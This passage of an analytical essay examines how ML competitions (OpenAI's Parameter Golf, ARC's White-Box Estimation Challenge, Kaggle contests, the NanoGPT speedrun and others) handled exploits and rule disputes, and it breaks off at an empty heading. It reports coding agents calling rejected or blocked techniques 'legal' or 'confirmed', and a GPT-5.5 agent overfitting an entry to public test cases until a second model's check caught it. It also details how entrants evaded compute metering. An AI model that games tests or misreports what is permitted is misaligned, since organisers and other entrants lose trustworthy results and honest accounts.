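The organisers' best reply is that entrants were free to choose how a model makes predictions, but not how its score is calculated. Even a formalist should side with them on the n-gram caches, because the contest measured bits per byte, and a cache whose probabilities sum to far more than 1 does not produce a number of bits per byte. Entrants also had some warning that a miscalculated score would not count. According to Mintlify's *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, entrants who changed the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens)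 had to "prove with certainty" that their score was correct, and would be disqualified if a bug unfairly improved it.

The case against SLOT and two-pass scoring depends more on the purpose claim. Those programs could apply the formula correctly to probabilities that summed to 1, but their scores were misleading. The programs had already learned from the text they were scored on, so a low score did not show that they could predict unseen text. This justified rejecting the scores, but the wording about evaluation methods made the techniques reasonable to try, and the organisers had no good grounds for treating the entrants as cheats. valerio-oai handled this well when ruling on RoyiRa's entry, rejecting it but thanking RoyiRa and encouraging further submissions.

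Maio saw the problem with SLOT himself, writing that "at some point, eval-time optimization becomes test-set memorization" and that he did not know where the line was. He stopped at 48 steps because the 64-step version seemed too aggressive to submit. When a careful entrant has to guess at the limit, the organisers need to publish a clearer one.

### How invalid ideas spread among agents

OpenAI says that the vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents. As a result, both good and bad ideas spread quickly. When an entry outside the guidelines had an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied it and kept building on the same invalid approach.

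Public notes attached to entrants' code show how this could happen. On 28 March, notes that credit Claude Sonnet 4.6 as co-author described the phrase cache in RoyiRa's entry as "proven" and "legal", although valerio-oai had already rejected the entry. On 4 April, notes co-written with Claude Opus 4.6 said that two pull requests "confirmed" SLOT was legal, although no organiser had accepted either. On 7 April, another participant's notes changed SLOT's status from "BLOCKED" to "DE FACTO IN USE" and listed resouer's entry at 0.9300 as open, two days after resouer closed it.

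The last two sets of notes cited an open pull request as evidence that a technique was allowed. People make this mistake too, but agents can produce finished code based on it much faster. Clearly labeling every unreviewed entry as not yet checked for compliance with the rules would have made the mistake less excusable.

At busy times OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day and could not inspect them all by hand. It built a bot based on Codex, its coding agent, to monitor new submissions and flag some for human review. OpenAI does not say in its retrospective how many submissions the bot flagged or how often it was right.

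Participants built their own tools to check entries. MatoTeziTanka used a program that searched entries' code for patterns found in earlier manual reviews. The program drafted comments from a template, and MatoTeziTanka spot-checked them. The comments included a request for entrants to report any misreading. OpenAI thought such tools seemed to help less experienced entrants avoid common mistakes.

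A favourable community review did not guarantee acceptance. In *Record*, deborahnelson8788726 (2026) claimed a score of 0.658 and advertised that MatoTeziTanka had found the entry clean, but it was closed and does not appear on the final leaderboard.

ClassicLarry suggested a simpler warning sign, a score below 1.05. Every such entry ClassicLarry had seen had something invalid that a coding agent could catch immediately. The threshold held up well, since OpenAI never accepted a score below it. A real breakthrough might have crossed 1.05, so a lower score didn't prove that an entry was invalid, but it was a good reason to review the entry before other people's agents copied it.

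### The final leaderboard

Near the end of the contest, an organiser, cocohearts, proposed an updated leaderboard, prepared with Codex, in *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard* (cocohearts, 2026). In the discussion, entrants argued about which entries had set a record when they appeared. One complained that a rival had confused the order by changing its score after opening its pull request.

codemath3000, who went on to win the contest, raised a question of validity about a later entry by samacqua. Before scoring began, the program warmed up its code by running training steps on the real validation text. samacqua replied that the effect was no larger than the normal variation between runs and offered to use artificial text instead. The accepted code still appeared to use validation text, according to codemath3000.

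samacqua's entry stayed on the leaderboard at 1.0734. Taken literally, it broke the rule that a program must score text before training on it, but the breach does not seem to have improved the score. Accepting it is defensible under the causation test. Still, replacing the text would have been easy, and the organisers should have required it, since they had rejected other entries for training on validation text before scoring it.

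After the contest, cocohearts audited another 192 pull requests, first with several Codex graders and then with a final check of the chronological order. Under a grace policy for late changes, an entry could count if its idea and code had been public before the cut-off and later changes only added results or made narrow fixes to comply with the rules (cocohearts, 2026). This was fair to entrants who had done the work in time but were still waiting for a last run.

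Sources disagree on the cut-off date. OpenAI's published terms end the contest just before 5 p.m. Pacific time on 30 April, while the audit gives 5 p.m. on 1 May. codemath3000's winning entry, which scored 1.0565, is dated 1 May and counted under the grace policy because it reran a design from an earlier pull request. Paudel and Sheshappanavar treat it as late. The runner-up, simonbissonnette, scored 1.0576 on 30 April, so a stricter reading could have changed who won.

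Disallowed entries also seem to have affected research on the contest. Paudel and Sheshappanavar set aside 48 scores below 0.9 as suspected leaks and compared techniques across the remaining 1,430 entries. Among the 429 that scored below 1.10, they found that entries with n-gram backoff (the cache that tries shorter phrases) scored 0.080 better on average than those without. They conclude that the technique improved even competitive entries.

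But if the entries without backoff all scored below 1.10, those with it must have averaged below 1.02, and OpenAI accepted no score below 1.0565. The finding therefore rests largely on scores the organisers never accepted, many of which may have come from the same faulty caches. Removing scores below 0.9 excluded the most implausible ones but kept any exploit with a more believable score.

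## How the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge priced computation it could not fully meter

Entrants in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge argued more about how much computing an entry had used than about how accurate it was. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does AI safety research, ran the contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Phase 1 ran from 18 June to 10 August 2026, after a short warm-up round, and Phase 2 closed on 17 October. The two phases together offered more than $150,000 in prizes.

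### The task

An entry was a program that received the weights of a neural network and estimated the network's average output. In Phase 1, each network took in 256 numbers and passed them through 32 layers. Every layer multiplied its inputs by a 256 × 256 table of weights and replaced negative results with zero. If x is the list of input numbers and W_k is the table of weights for layer k, then

h₀ = x, and h_k = max(0, W_k h_{k−1}) for k = 1 to 32.

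The weights were random, and the inputs followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The program had to estimate the average of each of the 256 numbers in h₃₂.

The obvious method is sampling, running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. One run takes a multiplication and an addition for each of about 2.1 million weights, or about 4.2 million operations. The budget was 272 billion operations per network, enough for about 65,000 runs. No formula gives the exact answer, so AIcrowd also used sampling to produce its reference values, with about 15,000 times as many runs as an entry's budget allowed, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

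For each network, the score was

score = mean squared error × max(0.1, C/B),

where C is the computing charged to the entry and B is the budget. Lower was better. If an entry exceeded the budget, the scorer replaced its answer with zeros.

This formula made the accuracy of the meter very important. After n runs, a sampler's squared error is about V/n, where V depends on how much the network's outputs vary. If each run costs c, the score is

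(V/n) × (cn/B) = Vc/B.

The number of runs cancels out of the score, provided the entry uses at least a tenth of the budget. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published entries, cites a test in which 65,000 runs on the full budget and 6,500 on a tenth of it got the same score. A sampler could therefore improve only by lowering V, for example by choosing inputs more cleverly, or by lowering c. Halving c halved the score, whether the entrant had made the arithmetic more efficient or the meter had failed to count half of it.

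### Why ARC cared about the method

ARC's interest in random networks comes from a problem with testing advanced AI. If a model behaves catastrophically on one input in a trillion, a million test runs will almost certainly miss that behaviour. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the alternative ARC is working towards, which is to estimate from the algorithm a model has learned how often such behaviour will occur, without needing an example of it.

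ARC calls methods of this kind "mechanistic". They work out the answer from the weights instead of running the network many times. One family, cumulant propagation, tracks statistics such as the mean and variance of each layer's values and calculates how the next layer changes them. ARC had already outperformed sampling this way on wide networks, but its methods stopped working well as networks got deeper.

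Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* permitted any approach, mechanistic or not, because ARC ultimately wanted the best algorithm, though it strongly expected that algorithm to be mechanistic. The contest's purpose claim was therefore that a low score showed an estimate was accurate relative to the amount of arithmetic used. Under that claim, getting arithmetic undercounted was an exploit, but clever sampling was legitimate optimisation, even though ARC found it less interesting.

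### Counting arithmetic and charging for time

Entrants did their arithmetic through flopscope, AIcrowd's replacement for NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work. Flopscope calculates the number of operations from the sizes of the arrays, so the count for a matrix multiplication doesn't depend on the computer's speed.

Flopscope could not count work done outside it, such as Python loops or calls to other libraries. AIcrowd let entrants use such code and charged for the time it took. AIcrowd's *Flopscope Primer* divides an entry's running time into flopscope's arithmetic, flopscope's own bookkeeping, and "residual" time, which is everything else. The total charge was

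C = F + λR,

where F is the number of counted operations, R is the residual time in seconds, and λ is 100 billion operations a second. For example, AIcrowd would charge an entry with 100 billion counted operations and half a second of residual time for 150 billion operations, or 55% of the Phase 1 budget. An entry with 2.72 seconds of residual time would use up the whole budget before flopscope counted anything.

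AIcrowd called λ an "unfavorable conversion rate", which was true for ordinary Python. A plain Python loop might do 10 million operations a second, so λ would convert each one into 10,000 counted operations. But the rate was favourable for anyone who could write fast enough code.

### The residual-time arbitrage

If unmetered code does v operations a second, each one is treated as λ/v counted operations. One participant estimated v for a modern processor core running well-optimised code. Such a core runs about 3 billion cycles a second and can start two vector instructions per cycle, each of which does a multiplication and an addition on 16 numbers. That makes 2 × 16 × 2 × 3 billion, or 192 billion operations a second, and the participant thought real programs would reach 150 to 200 billion.

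The computer that ran the entries originally gave each one 16 virtual processors, equivalent to eight physical cores. At peak speed, the prices would have been:

| Unmetered code | Operations a second | Cost of one operation, in counted operations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Python loop | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Optimised code, one core | 192 billion | 0.52 |
| Optimised code, eight cores | 1.5 trillion | 0.065 |

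Real programs rarely keep eight cores fully busy, so 0.065 is a lower limit. At that rate, 2.72 seconds would have allowed about 4.2 trillion operations, or 15 times the budget. An ordinary sampler could then have scored up to 15 times better without a better method.

Some entrants bundled their own versions of NumPy and compiled mathematical libraries with their entries, and ran efficient sampling outside the meter. AIcrowd checked a random selection of entries and found that the vast majority did not do this, but entries that did could rise to the top of the rankings and win prizes. A participant's forum post, *Recommendation*, reported that flopscope had counted less than 0.1% of the computing charged to some leading entries.

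The post also pointed out that the written rules expressly permitted compiled code and charged for its running time. ARC's announcement had warned against hacks such as changing the counts held in memory, but these entrants had not tampered with anything. They had accepted the published charge, which AIcrowd had set too low. The word "unfavorable" suggested that AIcrowd had not meant to give compiled code an advantage, but that is a weak basis for accusing anyone of cheating. The scores were still misleading, because they partly measured skill at writing fast code for a particular processor.

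Including running time in the score also made results depend on luck. According to *Recommendation*, identical files scored quite differently from one grading session to the next, because running time depends on what else the computer is doing. Counting operations was largely meant to avoid this variation.

### The August update

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) apologised for the confusion and limited entrants' code to one physical core, leaving seven for flopscope. AIcrowd kept λ at 100 billion but threatened to adjust the value if it found final entries designed to exploit the arbitrage. It also moved the Phase 1 deadline from 31 July to 10 August.

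The update also explained two repairs to flopscope's own prices, which AIcrowd had made in late July:

- Flopscope had charged the same for 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so an entrant could pack two 32-bit numbers into one 64-bit slot and get two results for the price of one. AIcrowd doubled the price of 64-bit operations.
- Copying and looking up data had been free, so an entrant could replace calculations with lookups in a large table. AIcrowd began charging one operation for each element copied and four for each element looked up.

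These repairs also hurt honest entrants. NumPy uses 64-bit numbers by default, so the charge for arithmetic roughly doubled for anyone who had kept the default. AIcrowd regraded all the affected entries, and the later deadline gave people time to switch to 32-bit arithmetic.

The one-core limit narrowed the gap but did not close it. One participant reported that the limit made the scores at the top of the leaderboard about six times worse, but that some entries were still doing almost all their computation outside flopscope. These entries were charged for 230 to 270 billion operations per network. Flopscope had counted between 2 and 13 million of those, and the rest came from 2.3 to 2.7 seconds of residual time. The participant estimated that arithmetic outside flopscope still added only about half as much to an entry's charge as arithmetic inside it.

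The participant suggested raising λ to match the speed of a core, with a margin. AIcrowd replied that a higher λ would disproportionately penalise the large majority of entrants, who used residual time for legitimate supporting work. For one published entry, jamesrahenry reports that residual time was only 0.171 seconds per network, or 0.37% of the running time, but made up 12.1% of the charge. Doubling λ would have worsened the entry's score by about 12%.

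That would matter in a close contest, but the same change would have hurt the arbitrage far more. An entry whose residual time already counted as 230 to 270 billion operations would have gone well over the budget and received zeros. A higher λ would therefore have been reasonable if AIcrowd had announced it while entrants could still adapt. Raising it after the deadline would have been much harder to justify, because honest entrants could no longer have cut their residual time. Some did not know what was causing it. *budget_summary_dict() cost grows with process history*, another forum post, describes how calling flopscope's own function for checking the budget could add substantial residual time.

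AIcrowd ruled that one large saving in computation, bit-packing, was legitimate. A 32-bit integer can hold 32 true-or-false values, and one operation can combine all of them with 32 others. A participant found that this cut the counted computation by a factor of 32 compared with handling the values separately. AIcrowd allowed it because flopscope cannot distinguish a packed integer from an ordinary one, and counting each packed value separately would multiply the count for all such integer operations by 32, packed or not.

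The ruling was right, but a better reason for it is that the saving is real, since a processor also combines 32 packed values in one step. An exploit is not legitimate just because the meter cannot detect it. The 64-bit trick deserved a different answer because a processor generally needs more resources for 64-bit arithmetic, so the old charge had been too low.

Entrants also had trouble finding out what limits applied. The published code stopped an entry after 30 seconds on one network and set an overall limit of 60 seconds. A participant found that AIcrowd's evaluator had let one entry run for 64.8 seconds without cutting it off. The participant had already abandoned several slower approaches because they believed the published figures.

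### What the validation policy prohibited

AIcrowd explained its policy for checking potential winners in two forum threads. In one, *How exactly is phase 1 submission validation going to work?*, a participant asked whether smaller accounting tricks would be treated leniently. The organisers expected to accept an optimisation if it was not "intentionally designed to circumvent Flopscope's metering" and used no more than γ = 10¹¹ unmetered operations a second. ARC would make the final decision.

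γ is a speed limit and not a total allowance. It has the same value as λ, but λ is the price of a second of residual time, while γ is the most arithmetic an entry may do in that second. AIcrowd's *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?* states the connection: nobody should do numerical work faster than λ while paying only λ for it. At exactly 100 billion operations a second, an operation costs the same inside and outside the meter. An entry could do 272 billion unmetered operations in 2.72 seconds at that speed, and AIcrowd would charge it for 272 billion. At 190 billion a second, the same entry would get 517 billion operations for the same charge.

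The speed condition is a good test because it identifies the unfair advantage directly. The intent condition is less useful, because an entrant who deliberately avoided flopscope but ran at half the permitted speed would have every operation counted double, which would disadvantage only that entrant. Intent matters more when the organisers are deciding whether to reprice an entry or disqualify it.

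AIcrowd's statements on that decision were not fully consistent. In the August update, it promised that finding an exploit would not in itself lead to disqualification, and that it would correct the price and rerun the affected entries. In one of the forum replies, it warned that deliberate circumvention "may" lead to disqualification. In the other, it said it would disqualify intentional circumvention and leave those entries out of the final standings. An entrant using compiled code, which the update still permitted, could not be sure which response to expect.

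Measuring the speed is also difficult. AIcrowd refused to set an automatic cut-off based on the share of an entry's computation that flopscope counted, because legitimate supporting code can lower that share too. Reviewers would instead read the code and estimate how much arithmetic it did. No single tool can do this for every program, so AIcrowd left these cases to ARC's technical judgment.

The estimate depends partly on what counts as one operation. AIcrowd's *flop counting model* treats a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while the participant who calculated 192 billion a second counted two. Under the first convention, the same core does 96 billion a second, which is just within the limit rather than far above it. The Phase 1 meter seems normally to have charged for both steps, since jamesrahenry calls it a bug that flopscope charged only for the multiplications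 in one case. A speed limit for unmetered work therefore needs to specify what counts as one operation.

Entrants had some protection against a wrong decision. They could ask privately about a technique before the deadline. Under AIcrowd's *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026), they could also nominate an entry that the automatic filters had rejected if they believed it made honest use of residual time. AIcrowd would then review it individually.

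### The 50 public networks

AIcrowd ran every Phase 1 entry on 50 public networks and 50 private ones, and ranked entrants by their results on the public set. In another dispute, unrelated to the meter, a participant in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 final evaluation question* pointed to an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but different numbers on the public ones. This was very unlikely by chance, and suggested that the entry treated the public networks specially.

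AIcrowd confirmed in the August update that some entries were overfitting to the public networks, and even to their names and ID numbers. An entry that looks for a network's name resembles the compiler that searched for "DONGARRA", but AIcrowd permitted it. Prizes would depend only on a later run on newly generated networks that no entrant had seen. Each team could choose up to two entries for that run, and AIcrowd would use enough networks to separate close competitors reliably.

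This was a sensible way to handle overfitting. Memorised answers are useless on new networks, so AIcrowd did not have to prove what anyone had intended. But the public leaderboard became less informative during the contest, and entrants who trusted it could waste time trying to match overfitted scores. Coding agents could also overfit without their operators' approval. jamesrahenry mentions a participant whose GPT-5.5 agent fitted an entry to the public test cases until a second model's check caught it.

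Using new networks does not prevent the residual-time arbitrage, because the arithmetic it exploits is undercounted on unseen networks too. AIcrowd therefore also needed the validation policy.

When Phase 1 closed, AIcrowd rescored the public leaderboard. jamesrahenry's survey, which the participant compiled with help from a language model, allows a comparison of several scores:

| Entry | Score, in units of 10⁻⁸ |
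|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, for comparison | 65 |
| Team Puffi's best entry | 9.1 |
| First place after the rescore | 1.8 |
| Removed entry | 0.15 |
| Removed entry | 0.0095 |

The better of the two removed entries had scored about 6,800 times better than ordinary sampling, and no published technique could explain its accuracy. jamesrahenry describes the leading scores as "removed, not explained", so outsiders do not know whether those entries used the arbitrage, a fault in flopscope, memorised answers or something else. Almost all the other scores stayed the same.

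One entrant, mliston, disclosed a fault that let an entry do about twice as much sampling without increasing the amount of computation counted against it. mliston's best public score relied on the fault, but mliston did not select that entry for the final run. The organisers wanted to encourage this conduct and had offered prizes of $500 to $5,000 for useful community contributions.

### Phase 2 bans outside computation

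AIcrowd stopped pricing unmetered computation in Phase 2 and prohibited it instead. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) sets out the main changes:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 256 wide, 32 layers | 1,024 wide, 16 layers |
| Budget per network | 272 billion operations | 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion |
| Computation outside flopscope | Charged by time | Prohibited |
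| λ | 100 billion operations a second | 0 |
| Residual time | Limited by the budget | At most 0.4 seconds |

An entry could now contain only Python code and data files. The code could control which flopscope operations ran but could not do significant arithmetic itself. AIcrowd listed prohibited techniques, such as compiled code and running several processes at once, and added that any other mechanism with the same effect was "equally prohibited". Entrants could therefore see the obvious cases in advance but could not defend a new trick on the grounds that it wasn't listed.

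With λ at zero, residual time no longer affected the score unless an entry exceeded the 0.4-second cap, in which case it received zeros for that network. AIcrowd called the cap a "plumbing allowance" for loops and bookkeeping. An entry that used this time for arithmetic still broke the rules, even if it stayed within the cap.

The cap mainly limited how much an entrant could gain from a hidden breach. At the Phase 1 rate of 100 billion operations a second, 0.4 seconds allows 40 billion operations, or about 1.8% of the Phase 2 budget. A fully used core might perform 77 billion, or 3.5%. This was a large improvement on Phase 1, when an entrant could have used the whole budget on residual time, which was counted at too low a rate. A few percent could still decide a close finish, which is presumably why AIcrowd promised extra scrutiny for entries with unusual residual time.

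The ban made legitimate work harder. Anyone whose Phase 1 program used NumPy or compiled code had to rewrite it. Entrants also became completely dependent on what flopscope charged for each operation, even if the charge was too high. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), a participant had observed in July that flopscope did not charge less for sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros and can be faster to multiply on real hardware. In Phase 1, an entrant could have written special code for them and been charged for the time it took, but Phase 2 removed that option.

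The challenge still did not count computing done before submission. Entries could include trained weights and lookup tables, and AIcrowd did not try to track the computing behind them. OpenAI restricted some work of this kind in Parameter Golf because it wanted to compare what entrants could train in ten minutes. ARC was comparing estimates of new random networks, so a table made in advance could not contain the answers. Computing in advance also did not guarantee a better score. One Phase 1 participant trained an estimator on about half a million networks, and it scored three times worse than ordinary sampling.

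The ban also did not ensure that flopscope counted computation correctly. Participants reported further counting errors during Phase 2, and AIcrowd planned to fix some of them and rerun the affected entries before letting teams choose their final ones. The original challenge page had promised that after Phase 2 began, the organisers would make only "operational fixes" that applied to everyone. Correcting a counting error arguably qualifies, but it can change the ranking as much as a new rule can. Letting teams see their revised scores before choosing was therefore an important safeguard.

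### A separate prize for ideas

The score measured how accurate an entry was relative to the computation it used, but not whether ARC learned anything about mechanistic estimation from it. In Phase 1, most of the best methods were variations on sampling, and many ran the network on carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones (quasi-Monte Carlo). Team Puffi's best entry used carefully chosen inputs and scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. Its mechanistic entry scored 165 × 10⁻⁸, about 18 times worse, but jamesrahenry considered it a real advance on earlier mechanistic methods.

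ARC responded partly by making the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, so that methods such as cumulant propagation could compete. This was a fair way to favour a type of method, because it changed the test for everyone at the start of a new phase. ARC did not take prizes away from entrants who had used sampling within the rules just because it preferred other methods.

ARC also reserved a fifth of the prize money for the best "algorithmic contribution", with $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) leaves the award to ARC's discretion but states that the judges would look for new mechanistic ideas that made the largest improvement over known methods. They would be less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance engineering, and incomprehensible code written by language models.

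Entrants for this prize had to submit a written explanation of one graded entry. They could use language models freely but had to disclose it and label any explanation they had not checked. ARC warned that it might skip an entry if its explanation made doubtful claims too confidently. At the July town hall, ARC said it expected to review about the top ten entries, so a method still needed a competitive score to be reviewed.

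A discretionary prize is easier to defend than a discretionary disqualification, because entrants who don't win it are not accused of anything and keep their rank. It also encourages entrants to explain their work. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the earlier version of jamesrahenry's survey, cites a participant who looked through 1,405 graded entries and found that 864 beat the participant's own and nearly all of those were undocumented. The score prizes gave entrants little reason to publish during the contest, although winners had to release their code under an open-source licence to collect the money.

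The disadvantage is that nobody can say exactly what "mechanistic" means. ARC had hoped to find a formal property to use in its place. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes the researchers' conjecture that some mechanistic method would always beat random sampling on "cumulative squared error", which is roughly the sum of the errors at every sample size. For random sampling, the sum is V/1 + V/2 + V/3 and so on, which grows without limit, while a better method can keep it finite. If the conjecture had been true, ARC might have been able to find mechanistic methods by searching for any method with a finite sum.

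An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC checked using the proof assistant Lean. Hilton and colleagues note that quasi-Monte Carlo methods often beat random sampling in the same way without being mechanistic. A scorer based on this measure would therefore have rewarded many of the sampling methods that ARC found less interesting. ARC still finds the measure useful as a guide for AI systems, but has less hope of finding a simple formal substitute for its own judgment.

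### Results

The original timetable set 1 October as the date for results, and a participant's later forum post gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners. As of early December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have published final standings for either phase, a list of disqualifications or a retrospective. They have promised a report with the final leaderboard and a classification of entrants' methods. Until they publish their decisions, outsiders cannot tell how strictly ARC applied the limit of 100 billion operations a second, or whether any entry lost a prize because of its author's intent.

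## How other competitions settled their disputes

The ARC challenge has not yet published its decisions on disputed entries, but the organisers of several older contests have published theirs on similar disputes. Some accepted the disputed entry or kept it on display. Others changed the rules for later entries, and a few removed entries or punished the people who made them.

### Accepted or kept on display

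In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other gets nothing. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played this game repeatedly. A program called tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both.

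In 2004 Graham Kendall of the University of Nottingham and others ran an anniversary tournament with 223 programs. Unlike Axelrod, the organisers invited researchers to enter more than one program (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*). The call for entries also explicitly allowed programs to work together (Slany and Kienreich, *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*). The organisers set no limit on team size.

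Rogers and his colleagues at the University of Southampton entered 112 programs, just over half the field. Each opened its games with a fixed series of moves that its team-mates could recognise. When a helper program recognised a leader program, it cooperated while the leader defected, which gave the leader nearly 1,000 points in a game of 200 rounds. The helpers always defected against programs from outside the team, which limited those opponents to about 200 points. The best Southampton program scored 117,057 points, 16% more than the best program from outside the team.

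Kendall let the win stand. Grossman (2004), in *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports that Kendall found nothing in the rules against the strategy and thought collusion was impossible to prevent. His decision is hard to fault, because the organisers had invited teams. But the win did not support the University of Southampton's (2004) claim that the team's solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy". The winning program played tit-for-tat against outsiders, and its advantage came from its helpers. Princeton CITP's *Tit for Tat* also rejected the conclusion that Southampton had surpassed the previous champion, tit-for-tat.

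Most of the harm fell on entrants with a single program. Slany and Kienreich's own individual program finished just behind GRIM, a standard program that always defects once its opponent has defected. They think GRIM did so well because it quickly stopped cooperating with the Southampton helpers, so the Southampton team probably also changed the order of the programs that finished below its top entries.

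Slany and Kienreich also objected to the limit on their own entries. After asking by email whether groups were welcome, they entered a leader with 11,110 clones to help it, but the organisers admitted only one clone. They estimate that 100 more clones would have put their leader 43% ahead of Southampton's. The organisers clearly needed some limit, but they had not published one, and they restricted this team's clones while accepting 112 programs from another team.

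For the 2005 tournament, the organizers capped each institution at 20 programs and added a league for individual programs. The cap did little to hinder the Southampton team, which had already said that about 20 would have been enough. The team again won the event in which the computer misplayed some moves at random. Another proposal was to repeatedly eliminate the program with the lowest total score, on the theory that helpers would go first. When Rogers and colleagues simulated this with a team of one leader and two helpers, that team's win rate rose from 86% to 100%. In games with random errors, the helpers scored well by cooperating with one another, so other programs were eliminated first.

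Slany and Kienreich suspected collusion even in the individual league, where two low-ranked programs seemed to sacrifice themselves for the winner. They concluded that they were most likely mistaken, because the same two programs also gave way to Slany and Kienreich's own entry without any arrangement to do so. They also argue that no program can decide in every case whether a group of programs is colluding.

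In 2018 the bank Santander kept a contest running on Kaggle after entrants found a leak. It offered $60,000 for the best predictions of the value of customers' future transactions, and 4,484 teams took part. The training data had 4,459 rows and almost 5,000 unlabelled columns, mostly zeros. In *Beating The Best*, Muir (2019) recalls that one participant reached an error of 0.70 while hundreds of others were stuck at 1.6 to 1.7. Errors were measured on a logarithmic scale, so the leader was typically wrong by a factor of about two and the others by a factor of about five.

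Santander had shuffled the rows and columns. Once Muir sorted them, neighbouring rows contained the same values shifted sideways, because they recorded the same customer's history at different times. So the value to be predicted for one row could appear as an ordinary input in another. Looking it up there fails the information test, because a bank predicting a customer's next transaction does not yet have the later record.

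Kaggle announced that it could not disclose the methods or the extent of the leak and that the host would "continue to run the competition as is". This hurt entrants who had not found the pattern, because they knew that some rivals had an advantage but not how to get it themselves. The entrants who found it can be partly defended, since working out what unlabelled data mean is a real skill, and Muir thought it led to simpler models that were easier to explain. But Santander already knew how it had arranged its own records. If it wanted to keep the data, it could at least have published the pattern so that everyone could use it.

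The organisers of a smaller contest on AIcrowd handled a leak even less clearly. In the forum thread *But what about the data leak?*, they promised either to supply new data or to give the affected problem zero weight, but did neither. One entrant had cited Kaggle's practice of letting leaked problems stand, but argued that testing on more data would be fairer.

The NanoGPT speedrun, on which Prime Intellect ran its two agents, has handled disputes more openly. On its main track, entrants compete to train a small language model fastest on eight H100 chips. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text from FineWeb, must be 3.28 or lower. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors submitted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes.

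The *Modded-NanoGPT* speedrun (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) has no clause about the spirit of the rules. It lists three rules, beyond which "anything and everything is fair game". One rule forbids changing the stream of tokens that the model reads. In January 2025 the entrant alexjc changed the stream anyway by using a different tokenizer, TokenMonster, and finished in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.992 minutes.

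The organisers did not count the run as a record, but they listed it under "notable runs" with an explanation of how it worked. TokenMonster needed a vocabulary only about half as large, which made the model's first and last layers smaller and faster. The rule makes sense because the speedrun measures loss per token, which an entrant could lower by choosing shorter tokens that are easier to predict. TokenMonster's tokens covered as many bytes on average as the old ones, so that concern hardly applied. The run was probably legitimate optimisation that broke a hard rule. Listing it separately kept the official times comparable and let other people learn from it, but denied alexjc a record.

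The organisers were more lenient with records 22 to 25, which missed the target. Entrants normally have to supply enough runs to show that their average loss is at most 3.28. The organisers had waived this requirement for changes that only made the code run faster, since these should not affect what the model learns. The holder of record 24 then tested several of these records and found an average loss of about 3.281.

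Jordan acknowledged that none of the four records was valid under the rules, but he upheld them all because the error was most likely his own. While retiming an earlier record on newer software, he had changed some constants in the code that later entrants built on, and changing them back would probably have fixed the loss. His decision was fair to the entrants, who had relied on his code and his waiver. But the waiver stayed in the rules, so a similar error could go unnoticed until somebody volunteered to check.

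### Changed for later entries

After record 21, in early 2025, the speedrun's organisers also changed how they timed runs. The old timing had left out two kinds of work. Each run began with ten untimed training steps, which were meant to warm up the software but also trained the model. Entrants could also use a compiler setting that spent about 25 minutes before the run searching for faster code.

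| Change | Effect on a run |
|---|---|
| Warm up on dummy data, and time every training step | about 0.85 seconds slower |
| Ban the compiler setting | about 3 seconds slower |

The compiler setting shortened training by three seconds but added 25 minutes of waiting, so it wastes time for anyone who wants to train the model once. The argument for allowing it is that someone who trains the same model hundreds of times would recover the time. The organisers accepted this argument for a second track with a larger model, where they permit the setting.

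The *Modded-NanoGPT* organisers let the holder of record 21 keep it and reran the entry under the new rules. Its time rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, or by 3.84 seconds, almost exactly the increase expected from the two changes. They listed both times and noted that the second was not a new record. Retiming also helped later entrants, because records 22, 23 and 24 were all slower than 2.933 minutes and would have looked like failures without a new baseline. The rerun took a little of the organisers' computing time, and hardly anyone else lost anything.

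Entrants lose more when organisers replace the whole task. In a 2018 Kaggle contest to predict how much customers of Google's online merchandise shop would spend, the organisers updated the data partway through and replaced the task with a "forward-looking" one. Under the revised instructions, reproduced in *Google Analytics Customer Revenue Predictions*, entrants had to predict spending from 1 December 2018 to 31 January 2019. The instructions do not include a reason for the change, but it meant that nobody could look up or leak the answers, because the spending had not happened yet. Entrants had to adapt their models and wait two months for the results.

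New data from the same source offer weaker protection. A participant in Kaggle's DRW contest on cryptocurrency prices wrote in *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition* that the host had cancelled all submissions because of malpractice and issued a new dataset. Two or three weeks later, 260 people had scores above 90%. The participant suspected that they were again using information from the future. If so, the host had cancelled everyone's submissions without fixing the fault.

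Organisers can sometimes repair a late change by giving everyone more time. In 2019 Criteo, an advertising company, ran a contest for programs that recommend products. An entrant complained in *Sudden rule changes and misleading competition deadline wasted our effort* (ykaneko1992, 2019) that Criteo had first said each team's best-scoring program would count, then announced a different rule shortly before an ambiguous deadline. At least three leading competitors seemed to have missed the final submission as a result. Criteo replied the same day, blaming technical trouble caused by heavy traffic. It extended the deadline to 3 December and raised the submission limit for everybody, and the entrant thanked it.

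### Removed or penalised

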